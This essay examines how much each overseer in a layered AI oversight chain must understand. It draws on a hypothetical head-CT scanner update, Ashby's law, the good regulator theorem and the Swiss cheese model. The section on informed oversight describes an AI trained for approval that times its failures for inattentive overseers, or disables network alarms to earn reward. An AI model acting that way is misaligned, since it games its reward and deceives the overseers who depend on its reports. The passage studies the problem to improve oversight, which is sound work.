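# How much of an AI system each overseer must understand in a layered oversight chain

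## The layers of an oversight chain and how a failure gets past them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. One person rarely does all of this. When a hospital buys software to read brain scans, doctors see each result, a safety team reviews the monthly figures, an outside firm may have tested the software, and a government agency allowed it onto the market. Together they form an oversight chain, which includes everyone who checks the AI system or checks someone else's checking. Lawmakers and the organisations that build and buy AI rely on such chains. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

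An oversight chain has several layers so that one may catch what another misses. How often that happens depends a good deal on what the people in each layer know. A chain can fail even when everyone in it works conscientiously.

### Who is in the chain

An operator uses or watches the system as it runs and can override individual outputs. A reviewer works inside the same organisation and examines samples, trends or the operators' work. An auditor comes from outside and tests either the system or the organisation's claims about it. A regulator is a public body that sets the rules, authorises or restricts systems and investigates failures.

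Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate human activity aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. It involves monitoring the system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Several people and organisations may share this work. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this definition, a doctor who signs off two hundred AI reports a day but prevents no harm is not overseeing the system effectively.

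*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control", meaning operational measures before or during use, from "oversight", meaning what happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance. Under these definitions, a doctor who overrides a wrong result in time is exercising control, perhaps prompted by oversight. Using "oversight" more broadly, to cover both, makes it easier to follow one failure through a whole chain.

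Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people watch the system as it runs and halt, change or override individual outputs before they do damage. In the systemic layer, people look across many cases and make slower, broader fixes by recalibrating or retraining the model or changing the workflow around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual obligations. The layers are roles, not individuals, so a radiologist may be both the tool's user and its real-time overseer.

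One of their worked examples is a tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans (computed tomography, which builds up a picture of the brain in slices). Operators sit in the real-time layer there, reviewers in the systemic one. With outside auditors split off from the regulators in the compliance layer, the division of labour comes out roughly like this:

| Role | Who, for a head-CT tool | What they look at | How often | What they can do |
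| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Radiologist reporting the scan | The tool's result for one patient, beside the images | Every case, as it comes | Override or ignore the result, get a second opinion |
| Reviewer | Senior radiologist, clinical safety officer | Alert rates, clusters of disagreement, incident reports | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents | Narrow the tool's use, suspend it, demand retraining |
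| Auditor | Outside testing firm | One version of the tool on a chosen set of scans, or the hospital's records | Once, or at intervals | Report findings, withhold approval |
| Regulator | Medical device authority | Compliance reports, audit findings, notices of harm | Periodically, and after serious incidents | Order corrections, restrict the tool, withdraw its certification |

Overseers with a less detailed view of the system have more power over it. The radiologist sees everything about one patient but can change only one report, while the regulator may never look at a scan but can withdraw the product from every hospital in the country. Even overseers who work closely with the system need not check everything, since monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

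### Holes and gaps

A hole is a failure that one layer had the job of catching and didn't, such as a bleed overlooked by a radiologist whose job is to read every scan. The term comes from the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each defence is a slice with holes in it. A gap is a failure that no layer had the job of catching, often because the evidence for it was split between layers. Gaube and colleagues make the related point that monitoring in general suffers when the relevant cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems".

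More time, better training or a better screen may close a hole, but they won't close a gap, because no one is assigned to catch the failure, however well each person does their existing job.

### Why an auditor with the operator's logs is not a backup

Backup checks and dependent checks look the same on an organisation chart. A backup check can catch a failure even if every other check has missed it, while a dependent check works only if an earlier check, or the information that came from it, was sound.

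An auditor who wants to know how well a hospital catches bleeds might ask for its logs, which record what the AI tool reported and what the radiologist decided for each scan. If the tool missed a bleed and the radiologist found it, the entries disagree and the auditor can count an error by the tool. If both missed it, the entries agree and the auditor counts a success. If the tool flagged a real bleed and the radiologist wrongly dismissed it, the log shows a false alarm. An auditor who works only from the log cannot identify any bleed the radiologist missed, and so is no backup for the operator. The log might still show other things, such as a doubling of overrides since March.

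Researchers face a milder form of the same problem when they look for errors only where two readers disagree. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, an AI tool and radiologists both assessed 4,946 scans, and another reader settled the cases where they disagreed. The study counted 267 bleeds, of which the radiologists had missed 29 and the AI had missed a different 33. This result supports using two readers, but the count could not include a bleed that both had missed, because it would have produced no disagreement.

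An audit can include scans that nobody had marked as a problem if it samples from all the scans. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024) did this in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, drawing a random sample from all the urgent adult head scans that 44 British hospitals had sent to a remote reading service. For software that clears normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* similarly proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the films the AI called normal. Somebody has to read the sampled images afresh, because an auditor who compares the tool with the original radiologist's report still depends on that radiologist.

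Whether a layer works as a backup also depends on the failure. An auditor who tests the tool on independently chosen scans doesn't rely on the radiologists having been right, but does rely on the hospital to report truthfully which equipment and software it is running.

### Task, system and chain knowledge

Besides being independent of the other layers, an overseer must understand the kinds of failure it is meant to catch. Manheim and Homewood observe that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened, and that human reviewers miss mistakes either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding needed to find that type of failure. Further review helps with fallibility, but a second reviewer who lacks the same understanding as the first will pass the same case.

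A layer may lack several kinds of knowledge. Task knowledge is knowing the work well enough to recognise a wrong result; a radiologist who can see a thin film of blood against the skull has it. System knowledge is knowing how the AI system behaves, where it fails and what changes its behaviour, for instance that a tool tuned on images from one scanner may do worse on another. Chain knowledge is knowing what the other layers check, assume and leave unchecked. A safety officer who learns that last year's audit covered only one make of scanner gains some of it.

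People can have any one of these without the others. An excellent radiologist may not know what makes the software fail, and the engineer who built it may be unable to read a scan. Chain knowledge is perhaps the easiest to leave out of a job description. In the head-CT example of Gaube and colleagues, the competences for radiologists and for the systemic layer include clinical skill and an understanding of the AI tool's limits. The other layers appear under reporting and coordination, as people to pass things to. The competence lists don't settle whether anyone should know what those people leave unchecked.

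### A scanner update

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI tool that flags suspected bleeding on head CT scans and moves the flagged scans to the front of the queue. Radiologists still read every scan. One weekend the scanner's manufacturer installs new image-processing software, which makes the images slightly sharper. The AI tool does not change, but from Monday it misses more bleeds in patients over eighty.

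The mechanism is realistic. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulates such an update, among other changes. The sharper images caused a sudden and substantial shift in the balance between sensitivity (the share of real cases the AI catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it does not flag). Such updates are largely outside the AI developer's control. The example here adds the assumption that the harm falls on one age group.

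Suppose the hospital does 1,000 head scans a month, 50 of which show a bleed, and the tool normally misses six of those 50. These rates are close to those in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, where 5.4% of scans showed a bleed and the AI missed 12.4% of the bleeds. Suppose also that a little over half the alerts are correct, as in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* (56.7%).

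| Per month | Before the update | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed bleeds, patients over eighty | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Missed bleeds, everyone else | 5 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Missed bleeds, all patients | 6 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| True alerts | 44 | 41 |
| False alerts | 34 | 34 |
| All alerts | 78 | 75 |

Twelve radiologists share the work, so three extra misses a month means one more for each radiologist every four months, on average. They expect the tool to miss a faint bleed in an elderly patient now and then, so a radiologist who spots one writes a correct report and moves on. The patient has still waited longer, because the scan never went to the front of the queue, and tired radiologists reassured by the missing flag will overlook some bleeds.

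The clinical safety officer watches the alert rate, which has fallen from 78 to 75. If alerts arrive at random, chance alone moves a monthly count of that size by about nine either way, and it would take nearly three years of counts to distinguish a drop of three from chance (by two standard errors, against a known baseline). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a live trial in which the women attending varied so much from week to week that the researchers singled out drift as hard to detect. The alert rate also leaves out the cases the tool missed, because it counts only what the tool flagged.

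The auditor tested the tool before the scanner's software was updated, and the results were accurate for images from the old software. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) propose fresh checks after any change of model, data or version. Because the AI tool's version number hasn't changed, this would help only if someone told the auditor about the scanner update and someone recognised the sharper images as a change of data.

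The remaining overseer is the regulator, who waits for reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that in the United States, manufacturers must report adverse events with medical devices, while reporting is optional for doctors and patients. In this hospital no radiologist thinks a single miss worth reporting, so the manufacturer has nothing to pass on. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports for 823 AI devices in the American database between 2010 and 2023, and more than 98% of them concerned fewer than five devices. Part of the problem, they argue, is that the system collects individual malfunctions one patient at a time, while many faults of AI devices show only across a large group of patients. One missed bleed, for example, is not obviously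 a malfunction, because the tool has always missed some.

The radiologists read the scans and the officer studied the figures, so none of this was ceremonial review. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, uses that term for formal sign-off without real questioning of the evidence. The hospital is not unusually careless either. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of AI in radiology as frequently manual, reactive and ad hoc, and lists scanner replacement among the causes of drift that can go unnoticed. Some of the researchers work for the company whose monitoring platform they were testing.

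Whether the failure was a hole or a gap depends on which duties the hospital had written down for the safety officer. In the example by Gaube and colleagues, the systemic layer's duties include finding systematic bias against specific patient groups. If this officer had been given that duty, the failure would be a hole. The officer was instead assigned to watch the alert rate and did so, which makes the failure a gap.

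Breaking the misses down by patient age would have revealed the signal. If the tool were working as it always had, nine or more misses out of 50 would occur by chance in about one month in seven, but four or more out of ten among patients over 80 would occur in only about one month in eighty. Someone who checked twenty such groups every month would still get about three false alarms a year. To make the comparison, somebody needed the radiologists' corrections, the patients' ages and a reason to look at age, and the date of the scanner update would have helped. The radiologists had the corrections and an engineer had the date, but nobody had a reason to look at age.

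## What an overseer must know to notice and correct a failure

What an overseer must understand depends on which failures they are there to catch and what they can do about them. The safety officer in the scanner example could have caught the failure by counting missed bleeds by age group each month, and contained it by ordering staff to stop relying on the tool for patients over eighty. Neither step required any knowledge of neural networks. The same count would not reveal that a tool was leaking patients' names.

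How much an overseer must understand therefore always depends on which failures they are expected to catch and which interventions are available to them. When one of those failures occurs, they must notice in time and choose an intervention that prevents the harm or reduces it to an acceptable level. They must also mostly leave the system alone when nothing is wrong. A radiologist who asked for a second opinion on every scan would catch many errors but would stop the department from getting through its work.

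An overseer must be able to tell apart situations that call for different interventions, but not those that call for the same one. For example, a radiologist who sees that an alert is wrong will dismiss it whether a metal implant or a restless patient caused the error. The radiologist therefore doesn't need to know the cause, but an engineer who has to fix the tool does.

The intervention also determines how precise the overseer has to be. Suppose that missing a bleed is a hundred times as bad as asking for an unnecessary second opinion, and that a second opinion always finds the bleed. The radiologist should then ask for one whenever the chance of a hidden bleed is above 1%. To make this decision, the radiologist has to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, but not a 5% chance from a 50% chance, since both of those justify a second opinion.

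In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make knowledge one of four conditions for effective oversight. They call it epistemic access and define it as sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation, which in practice means knowing that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. The other three conditions are the power to change something, control over one's own behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. Overseers can be ignorant of parts of their situation as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness a given setting requires, so a hospital might not be able to work out from their definition alone what to teach its radiologists.

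### Information the overseer can use

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers collect cues until they have enough evidence to act. This works only if the relevant information is available and the overseers detect it and interpret it correctly.

The safety officer in the scanner example lacked the information. Training would not have helped, because the alert rate did not show missed bleeds. If the monthly report had listed misses by age on page forty, the officer might have had the information but failed to detect it, and a better layout or an automatic warning could have helped. The radiologists had noticed individual misses, so their difficulty was interpretation. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear standards for what counts as a problem. One such standard would have been a rule that radiologists report every miss in the first month after a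 change to the scanner.

Explanations of the AI's output can also serve as cues, although Gaube and colleagues warn that explainability and transparency do not guarantee real understanding. An overseer who has understood the problem then needs the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for interventions that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button.

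Manheim and Homewood ask for more, arguing that an overseer generally needs to understand a system's inputs and outputs, its design and components, how the parts interact, and how the system responds to different kinds of change. They add that the details differ greatly from one system to another. Few radiologists know this much about the software they use. Control theorists have argued since the 1950s about how much of this kind of knowledge a controller can do without.

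### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby was a psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), he wrote that "only variety can destroy variety", meaning that a regulator (anything meant to keep outcomes steady) needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces.

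Suppose that eight different disturbances can hit a system and the regulator has two responses. Ashby's premise is that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes. With only two responses to share among eight disturbances, the regulator must use one of them for at least four disturbances, and those four will come out differently. At least four kinds of outcome remain, however clever the regulator is. In the following case it can get down to exactly four:

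| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome after response A | w | x | y | z | p | q | r | s |
| Outcome after response B | p | q | r | s | w | x | y | z |

The regulator limits the outcomes to w, x, y and z by giving response A to disturbances 1 to 4 and response B to the rest. It would need eight responses to hold the outcome constant.

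Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances, V(R) the variety of responses, and K the variety that passive buffering absorbs. For example, eight equally likely disturbances have a variety of 3 bits, and two responses have a variety of 1 bit. Without buffering, at least 2 bits remain, or four equally likely outcomes. Buffering that absorbed one bit would lower that minimum to two outcomes.

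Strictly, this limit is on responses, but a lack of information has the same effect. A regulator with eight responses and a display that shows only "normal" or "abnormal" will still treat at least four of the disturbances alike. Giving an overseer more ways to intervene doesn't help if they can't tell when to use each one.

When Ashby's law is applied to human oversight, its weak point is the premise that the same response to different disturbances must produce different outcomes. The head-CT tool might go wrong in eight ways, but if the safety officer switches it off, radiologists read an unsorted queue in all eight cases. If the hospital can live with that, the officer may need only two responses, on and off. The law also doesn't cover whether the remaining outcomes are bad. If the four that remain are scans read after five, ten, fifteen and twenty minutes, the hospital may be happy with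 all of them.

The law matters more when the system has to keep running. A driverless car on a motorway can't safely respond to every fault by stopping immediately, and a hospital that has cut its night staff because it has an AI tool can't just turn the tool off. As an organisation comes to depend on an AI system, its overseers can no longer simply stop it, and they must distinguish more kinds of fault.

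### Must a good regulator be a model?

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later set out to show something stronger, that regulating anything well requires making a model of it (Conant and Ashby, 1970, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*). If that were true in the ordinary sense of "model", every overseer would need a working picture of the AI system to do the job well.

Their proof concerns a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator chooses a response, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby define the best regulator as the one that makes outcomes as predictable as possible. Formally, it minimises their entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. (Predictable isn't the same as good, since a tool that missed every bleed would be perfectly predictable. Conant and Ashby chose entropy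 partly because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure.)

In any given state, all the responses that a best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction made the outcomes' probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy. That is impossible if the regulator is already the best. The regulator can therefore drop all but one response in each state without changing the outcome. It then follows a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby count such a regulator as a model of the system.

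"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" acknowledges that other regulators may do equally well without being models in this sense, but calls them "unnecessarily complex". It also notes that if the system's statistics change slowly, the rule has to change with them. An overseer's rule of thumb for when to trust the head-CT tool would likewise need revising after the scanner update.

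John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. One of his complaints is that the theorem's notion of a model is too weak. A regulator that merely copies the state it sees would count as a model, and so would one that gives the same response in every state, if that response happened to be best. Another is that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which human overseers rarely do.

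Wentworth repairs the proof to cover regulators with incomplete evidence, but the conclusion is still about behaviour. The best regulator without needless complexity acts as if it had worked out how likely each state was and then chosen a response. It need not actually work out those probabilities. A technician following a well-designed checklist might make exactly the same decisions as an expert without any of the expert's understanding.

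Wentworth also asks when a regulator really must hold a model, and his answer is more useful for oversight. His regulator observes something about the system, stores what it needs, and only later finds out which decision it faces. It should store as little as possible. The decisions it might face are varied enough that any two different sets of beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them. Under these conditions, the best regulator has to store the equivalent of a full set of probabilities for the states of the system, given what it observed, because with less it would get some possible decision wrong.

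An overseer who faces many different unforeseen decisions needs a real model more than one who faces the same decision every day. A radiologist deciding about one scan can look, decide and move on. The safety officer is closer to Wentworth's case, because they may have to use this year's experience to answer next year's questions about a new scanner or a different group of patients.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a different theorem that applies more broadly. Whenever an agent keeps a system within an acceptable range, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. Those beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's interpretation, not of the agent alone. This is how Virgo and colleagues explain simple artificial agents that do their tasks with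 no apparent model. Their theorem does not prove that a regulator needs engineers on its staff.

A fairly modest version of the 1970 claim survives, which is that a good overseer's response has to change when the system's state changes in a way that matters to the outcome. How the overseer does this, whether by understanding the system or following a checklist, is a separate question.

### Knowing what the AI knows

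Conant and Ashby give snow at an airport as an example of a disturbance. Snow falls whether or not the control tower is attentive, but an AI system trained to win its overseer's approval can end up acting much as if it timed its failures for when the overseer is least attentive. This possibility motivates the problem of informed oversight, raised by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

The argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries out actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. It runs roughly as follows:

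1. The overseer rates the AI's actions, and training makes highly rated actions more likely.
2. The AI may learn things about whether an action is good that the overseer doesn't know.
3. Some actions will then look good to the overseer even though the AI has information showing that they are bad.
4. Training rewards these actions as much as the good ones, and more if they look better.
5. To make training favour good actions, the overseer must therefore know, or be able to draw out, whatever the AI knows about how good each action is.

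Suppose a company trains an AI to defend its network and gives a high reward whenever no attack seems to have happened. The AI could earn the reward by stopping attacks, or by disabling the alarms that would have revealed them. An overseer who could see every bit that crossed the network might still not notice the difference, because they might not understand what the data meant.

Even an overseer that is more intelligent than the system it oversees can miss a failure. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that rewards a weaker agent A for an action y. The reward B(y) gives A the right incentive if it is an "efficient" estimate of the action's true value U(y) relative to A, which means that A can't predict whether B's estimate will be too high or too low. If A can predict that B overrates a certain kind of action, A gains by taking that kind of action more often. An art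 teacher who paints far better than a student may still give top marks to a copy of a painting the teacher has never seen, because only the student knows it is a copy.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define how well informed the overseer must be. The overseer's beliefs "dominate" the AI's if a third party who knew what both believed about a question would adopt the overseer's belief and learn nothing further from the AI's. Formally, E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ], where E is the third party's expectation, E₁ is the overseer's, X is any bounded quantity, and Φ is any suitably simple fact about the two sets of beliefs. If the radiologist puts the chance of a bleed at 10% and the tool puts it at 70%, a third party for whom the radiologist dominates the tool will say 10%. Dominance depends on who the third party is, which Christiano regards as a drawback of the definition.

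Dominance is a demanding standard. Christiano's hard case is a program that a computer search finds because it predicts well, although nobody knows why it works. Its record gives people a reason to believe it, so an overseer can't simply ignore it. In the hospital study described earlier, radiologists don't dominate the AI tool, because each caught bleeds that the other missed. Hospitals can still benefit from such a tool, which suggests that many kinds of oversight don't require dominance.

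### When an overseer can manage with less

Overseers could reply to Christiano by giving a low rating to anything they don't understand, which would be safe in one respect but could rule out useful proposals. If an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow, its overseers would have to reject a design that might work very well. It is also hard to say which actions an overseer understands, since nearly every action has some consequences that nobody foresaw.

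The argument is much weaker for tools that never learn from their overseer's approval. A typical head-CT tool learns from labelled scans. It may well miss the same faint bleeds as the radiologists who use it, but nothing in its training rewards it for finding their blind spots. Informed oversight is a more serious problem for AI agents whose training depends on ratings of work that the raters can't fully check.

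Sometimes an overseer can wait and judge the result. Anyone can see by the next day that a weather forecast was wrong, without understanding the forecasting model. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it inferior. In their example, one mechanism in a cow's brain generates heat only after the cow's blood has cooled, while nerves in the skin detect cold air and start the response before the blood cools. An overseer who reacts only to bad results is like the first mechanism, because some harm has to happen before they act. That is tolerable when errors are small and reversible, but much less so when the error is an untreated bleed in the brain. Waiting for results fails altogether if the AI can tamper with the evidence, as in the network example.

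Other work is hard to do but easy to check. During the alignment researcher Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member gave the example of digital signatures, which are very hard to produce without the secret key but which anyone can verify. Leike claimed that checking is also easier than doing in academic research, including alignment research. Methods such as debate, critique and breaking a task into parts are meant to make checking easier still.

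How much a check helps depends on what the overseer checks. A valid signature, for example, doesn't show that the signed document is true. When a tool marks a suspected bleed on a head CT, the radiologist can check the marked spot. Missed bleeds matter most here and are the hardest to check, because when the tool marks nothing, the radiologist has to search the whole scan, which is as much work as reading it without the tool.

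Organisations can also limit what the system is able to do. If a head-CT tool can only move scans up the queue, and radiologists still read all of them with the same care, a missed bleed delays the patient's care. The same mistake can do far more damage if the tool can report a scan as normal by itself. Manheim and Homewood point out that engineers routinely build fixed limits into simple systems such as fuel injector pumps, which work too quickly for a person to supervise. Such limits are enough without human oversight only if somebody has specified every relevant situation in advance, which Manheim and Homewood consider impossible if the context changes or the system's scope of action is open-ended. Limits reduce what the operator has to know, but the designer must understand the system and its surroundings well enough to set them.

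### Leveson's four conditions

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, says in *Engineering a Safer World* that a controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, a means of acting on the thing it controls, feedback about that thing's state, and a model of it. This requires more than a rule about when to press a button but much less than all the information the system has.

Leveson calls this last item the process model. It covers the current state of the system being controlled, how that state can change, and what the controller's own actions will do. A thermostat needs only a couple of variables in its process model, while an air traffic controller needs many. In her account, many accidents begin when the process model no longer matches reality and the controller takes an action that would have been right if the model were accurate.

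Each higher layer of an oversight chain mostly controls the layer below it. Leveson's scheme builds on the work of Jens Rasmussen, who described safety as a problem of control at every level from government to the front-line worker. A safety officer needs an accurate picture of how radiologists and the AI tool work together, and a regulator needs an accurate picture of how manufacturers and hospitals behave. Neither has to know what happens inside the network unless it changes what they should do.

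The scanner update shows how specific the missing knowledge can be. The officer had a goal, the power to suspend the tool and a monthly figure as feedback. The one error in the officer's process model was the assumption that the alert rate would change if the tool got worse. Correcting that assumption would have taken a few minutes and helped more than a course on neural networks.

Leveson requires the process model to be accurate, but what counts as accurate is debatable because no model includes everything. The officer's model could have been right about the radiologists, the tool and the queue and still have left out the scanner's software. A workable test is whether the model distinguishes between situations that call for different interventions. The officer's model should therefore include the scanner's software, because an update may be a reason to suspend the tool, but it probably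 doesn't need to include the make of the hospital's monitors.

Modelling only the layer below also carries a risk. An officer with an excellent process model of the radiologists can infer that they and the tool must sometimes miss the same bleed, and perhaps roughly how often, but not in which patients. If the officer's only feedback is the radiologists' reports, the officer's check still depends on theirs.

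### An engineer, a clinician and a guard

An engineer who knows the head-CT tool's network thoroughly but can't read a scan still understands enough to notice and correct a software fault that makes the tool give every patient the same score. The engineer can spot the fault from the scores alone and restore the previous version. After the scanner update, the engineer might notice that scores for patients over eighty had dropped. The tool could be missing bleeds, or fewer elderly patients could have had bleeds that month, and these call for different responses. The engineer can't tell which happened without someone who can read the scans. With correct readings for a large enough sample, the engineer could measure the problem and recalibrate the tool, but the recalibration would be only as accurate as the readings.

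A clinician who reads scans expertly but knows nothing about the network is well placed to catch a wrong result for a single patient. Sterz and colleagues similarly say that physicians with more expertise in a disease are better at recognising a system's wrong diagnoses. The clinician can then write a correct report without knowing why the tool went wrong, but would need to know more to decide whether the hospital should retrain the tool, change its alert threshold or stop using it for some patients.

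Even when judging single patients, a clinician who is short of time would benefit from knowing where the tool tends to fail. A clinician with two hundred scans to get through has to decide which deserve a longer look, and would choose better knowing that the tool has become unreliable for patients over eighty. The same knowledge adds little for a clinician who reads every scan with full attention.

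A guard beside a factory robot might have only one instruction, to press stop if anyone crosses a yellow line while the arm is moving, and know nothing about the robot's software or the product it assembles. Sterz and colleagues count even a reflexive press of the button, milliseconds before an injury, as effective oversight. The guard would know enough to prevent collisions, provided that the button works, the arm halts in time and a stationary arm is safe, but not enough to notice the robot fitting the wrong bolt.

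The instruction works because somebody else measured how far the arm reaches and how quickly it stops. If the factory installs an arm that reaches half a metre further and leaves the line where it was, the robot can hit someone standing on the side marked as safe, even though the guard followed the instruction. Someone who knows about the new arm has to move the line, but the guard doesn't need to understand robotics.

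## When several imperfect checks make a safe chain

What one overseer needs to know depends on what the others catch. The guard beside the robot will never notice a wrong bolt, but that doesn't matter if somebody later in the chain will. Three mediocre checks can make a very safe chain, or one that is little better than its best check, depending largely on whether they miss the same failures.

### The Swiss cheese model

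The best-known picture of layered checks is the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, published in 1990. In this model, an organisation's defences stand one behind another like slices of cheese, with holes that keep changing size and position. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up for a moment and a hazard passes through.

Active failures are unsafe acts directly linked to an accident, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct alert. Latent conditions can exist for months or years before they contribute to an accident. A pharmacy that keeps two drugs in similar packaging on the same shelf has created a latent condition, and so has a hospital that tells its safety officer to watch only the alert rate.

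Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, reports Reason's view that most significant human errors are latent, especially in systems with backups, where a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. A backup can therefore hide the weakness it makes up for. If radiologists catch everything the AI tool misses, no patient comes to harm, and the hospital may never find out how much the tool has been missing.

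Until about 1992, researchers tried to merge the picture with the Dutch psychologist Willem Albert Wagenaar's theory of accident causes. Diagrams from that period label the slices with terms such as "latent failures", "preconditions" and "active failures", and each slice is a step towards an accident. In later versions, every slice is a defence, and active failures and latent conditions explain why it has holes. Reason also came to prefer "latent conditions" to "latent failures", because the decision that created one may not have been a mistake. An oversight chain fits the later version, with each overseer as a slice.

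Critics say the Swiss cheese model leaves out most of what an investigator wants to know. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objected that it doesn't explain where the holes are, what they consist of, why they move or how they come to line up. People who use the model also interpret it differently. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Thomas Perneger (2005) asked 85 people who said they knew the model well about 23 interpretations of it. Most of them were recruited through their interest in health-care quality. They agreed with his reading on about two thirds of the items, compared with the half expected from guessing.

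Another complaint is that real defences affect one another, while slices of cheese just stand there. Downer describes a DC-10 airliner whose tail engine exploded in July 1989. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems so that it could lose one or two, and shrapnel from the engine cut all three. Defences can also weaken each other through the people who rely on them. NASA had long known that the O-rings sealing the Space Shuttle's boosters were troublesome, but behind each one sat a second O-ring, and this made engineers more confident than they should have been before the Challenger disaster. (People may also simply do less when they share a check, each expecting the other to take up the slack.)

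The model also predicts very little. People can describe any accident afterward as a set of holes that lined up, but the model gives no estimate beforehand of how often that will happen.

Defenders reply that Reason offered a way of thinking about accidents, which shouldn't be faulted for not being a calculation. In their review of the dispute, *Good and bad reasons* (2020), Justin Larouzee and Jean-Christophe Le Coze argued that the model remains relevant, partly because high-risk industries still use it. Engineers in the oil and gas industry have made the model less vague by tying each slice to a particular safety system. The same can work for an oversight chain. Once a hospital has written down which failures each layer must catch, it is clear enough what counts as a hole. But the model doesn't help estimate the chance that the holes line up.

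### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of failures, independently of one another. The chance that a failure gets past all three is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from one cause that defeats all three checks at once. That cause lets 1% of failures through. Each check also misses about 9.1% of the other 99%, and the failures among these that get past all three checks are about 0.07% of the total. The whole chain misses about 1.1% of failures, or 107 in 10,000, although each check is as good as before.

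| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The fourth check hardly helps, and adding more won't bring the combined miss rate below 1%. Halving the shared part, to a twentieth of each check's misses, would lower the rate for three checks to about 0.6%.

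Shared causes are easy to overlook because they often lie outside the thing that people are checking. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. A 747 can fly on one engine, and the industry considered a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of such a failure as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash cloud. In an oversight chain, the shared cause might be a manufacturer's summary that the reviewer, the auditor and the regulator all rely on.

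The shared cause can also be a person. The same staff serviced all three engines on a Lockheed L-1011 and left out the O-rings that keep oil from leaking on each one. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine.

Extra layers can do harm. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, independently of the others, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft, through an explosion or because every engine has failed, is about 2.8% per flight. With four engines it is about 3.9%, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of total engine failure. Similarly, an overseer who can halt a useful system can halt it wrongly, so each overseer with that power adds a little to the risk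 of a wrongful halt.

### Why separate checkers miss the same cases

Checks can also fail together without an outside event such as an ash cloud, because some cases are hard for all of them. Software engineers worked this out in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer.

Using several copies of one program would be pointless, because they would all contain the same mistakes. In June 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down when it received a number too large for it to handle. Its identical backup shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up 39 seconds into its first flight. Programs written by separate teams would hopefully contain different mistakes.

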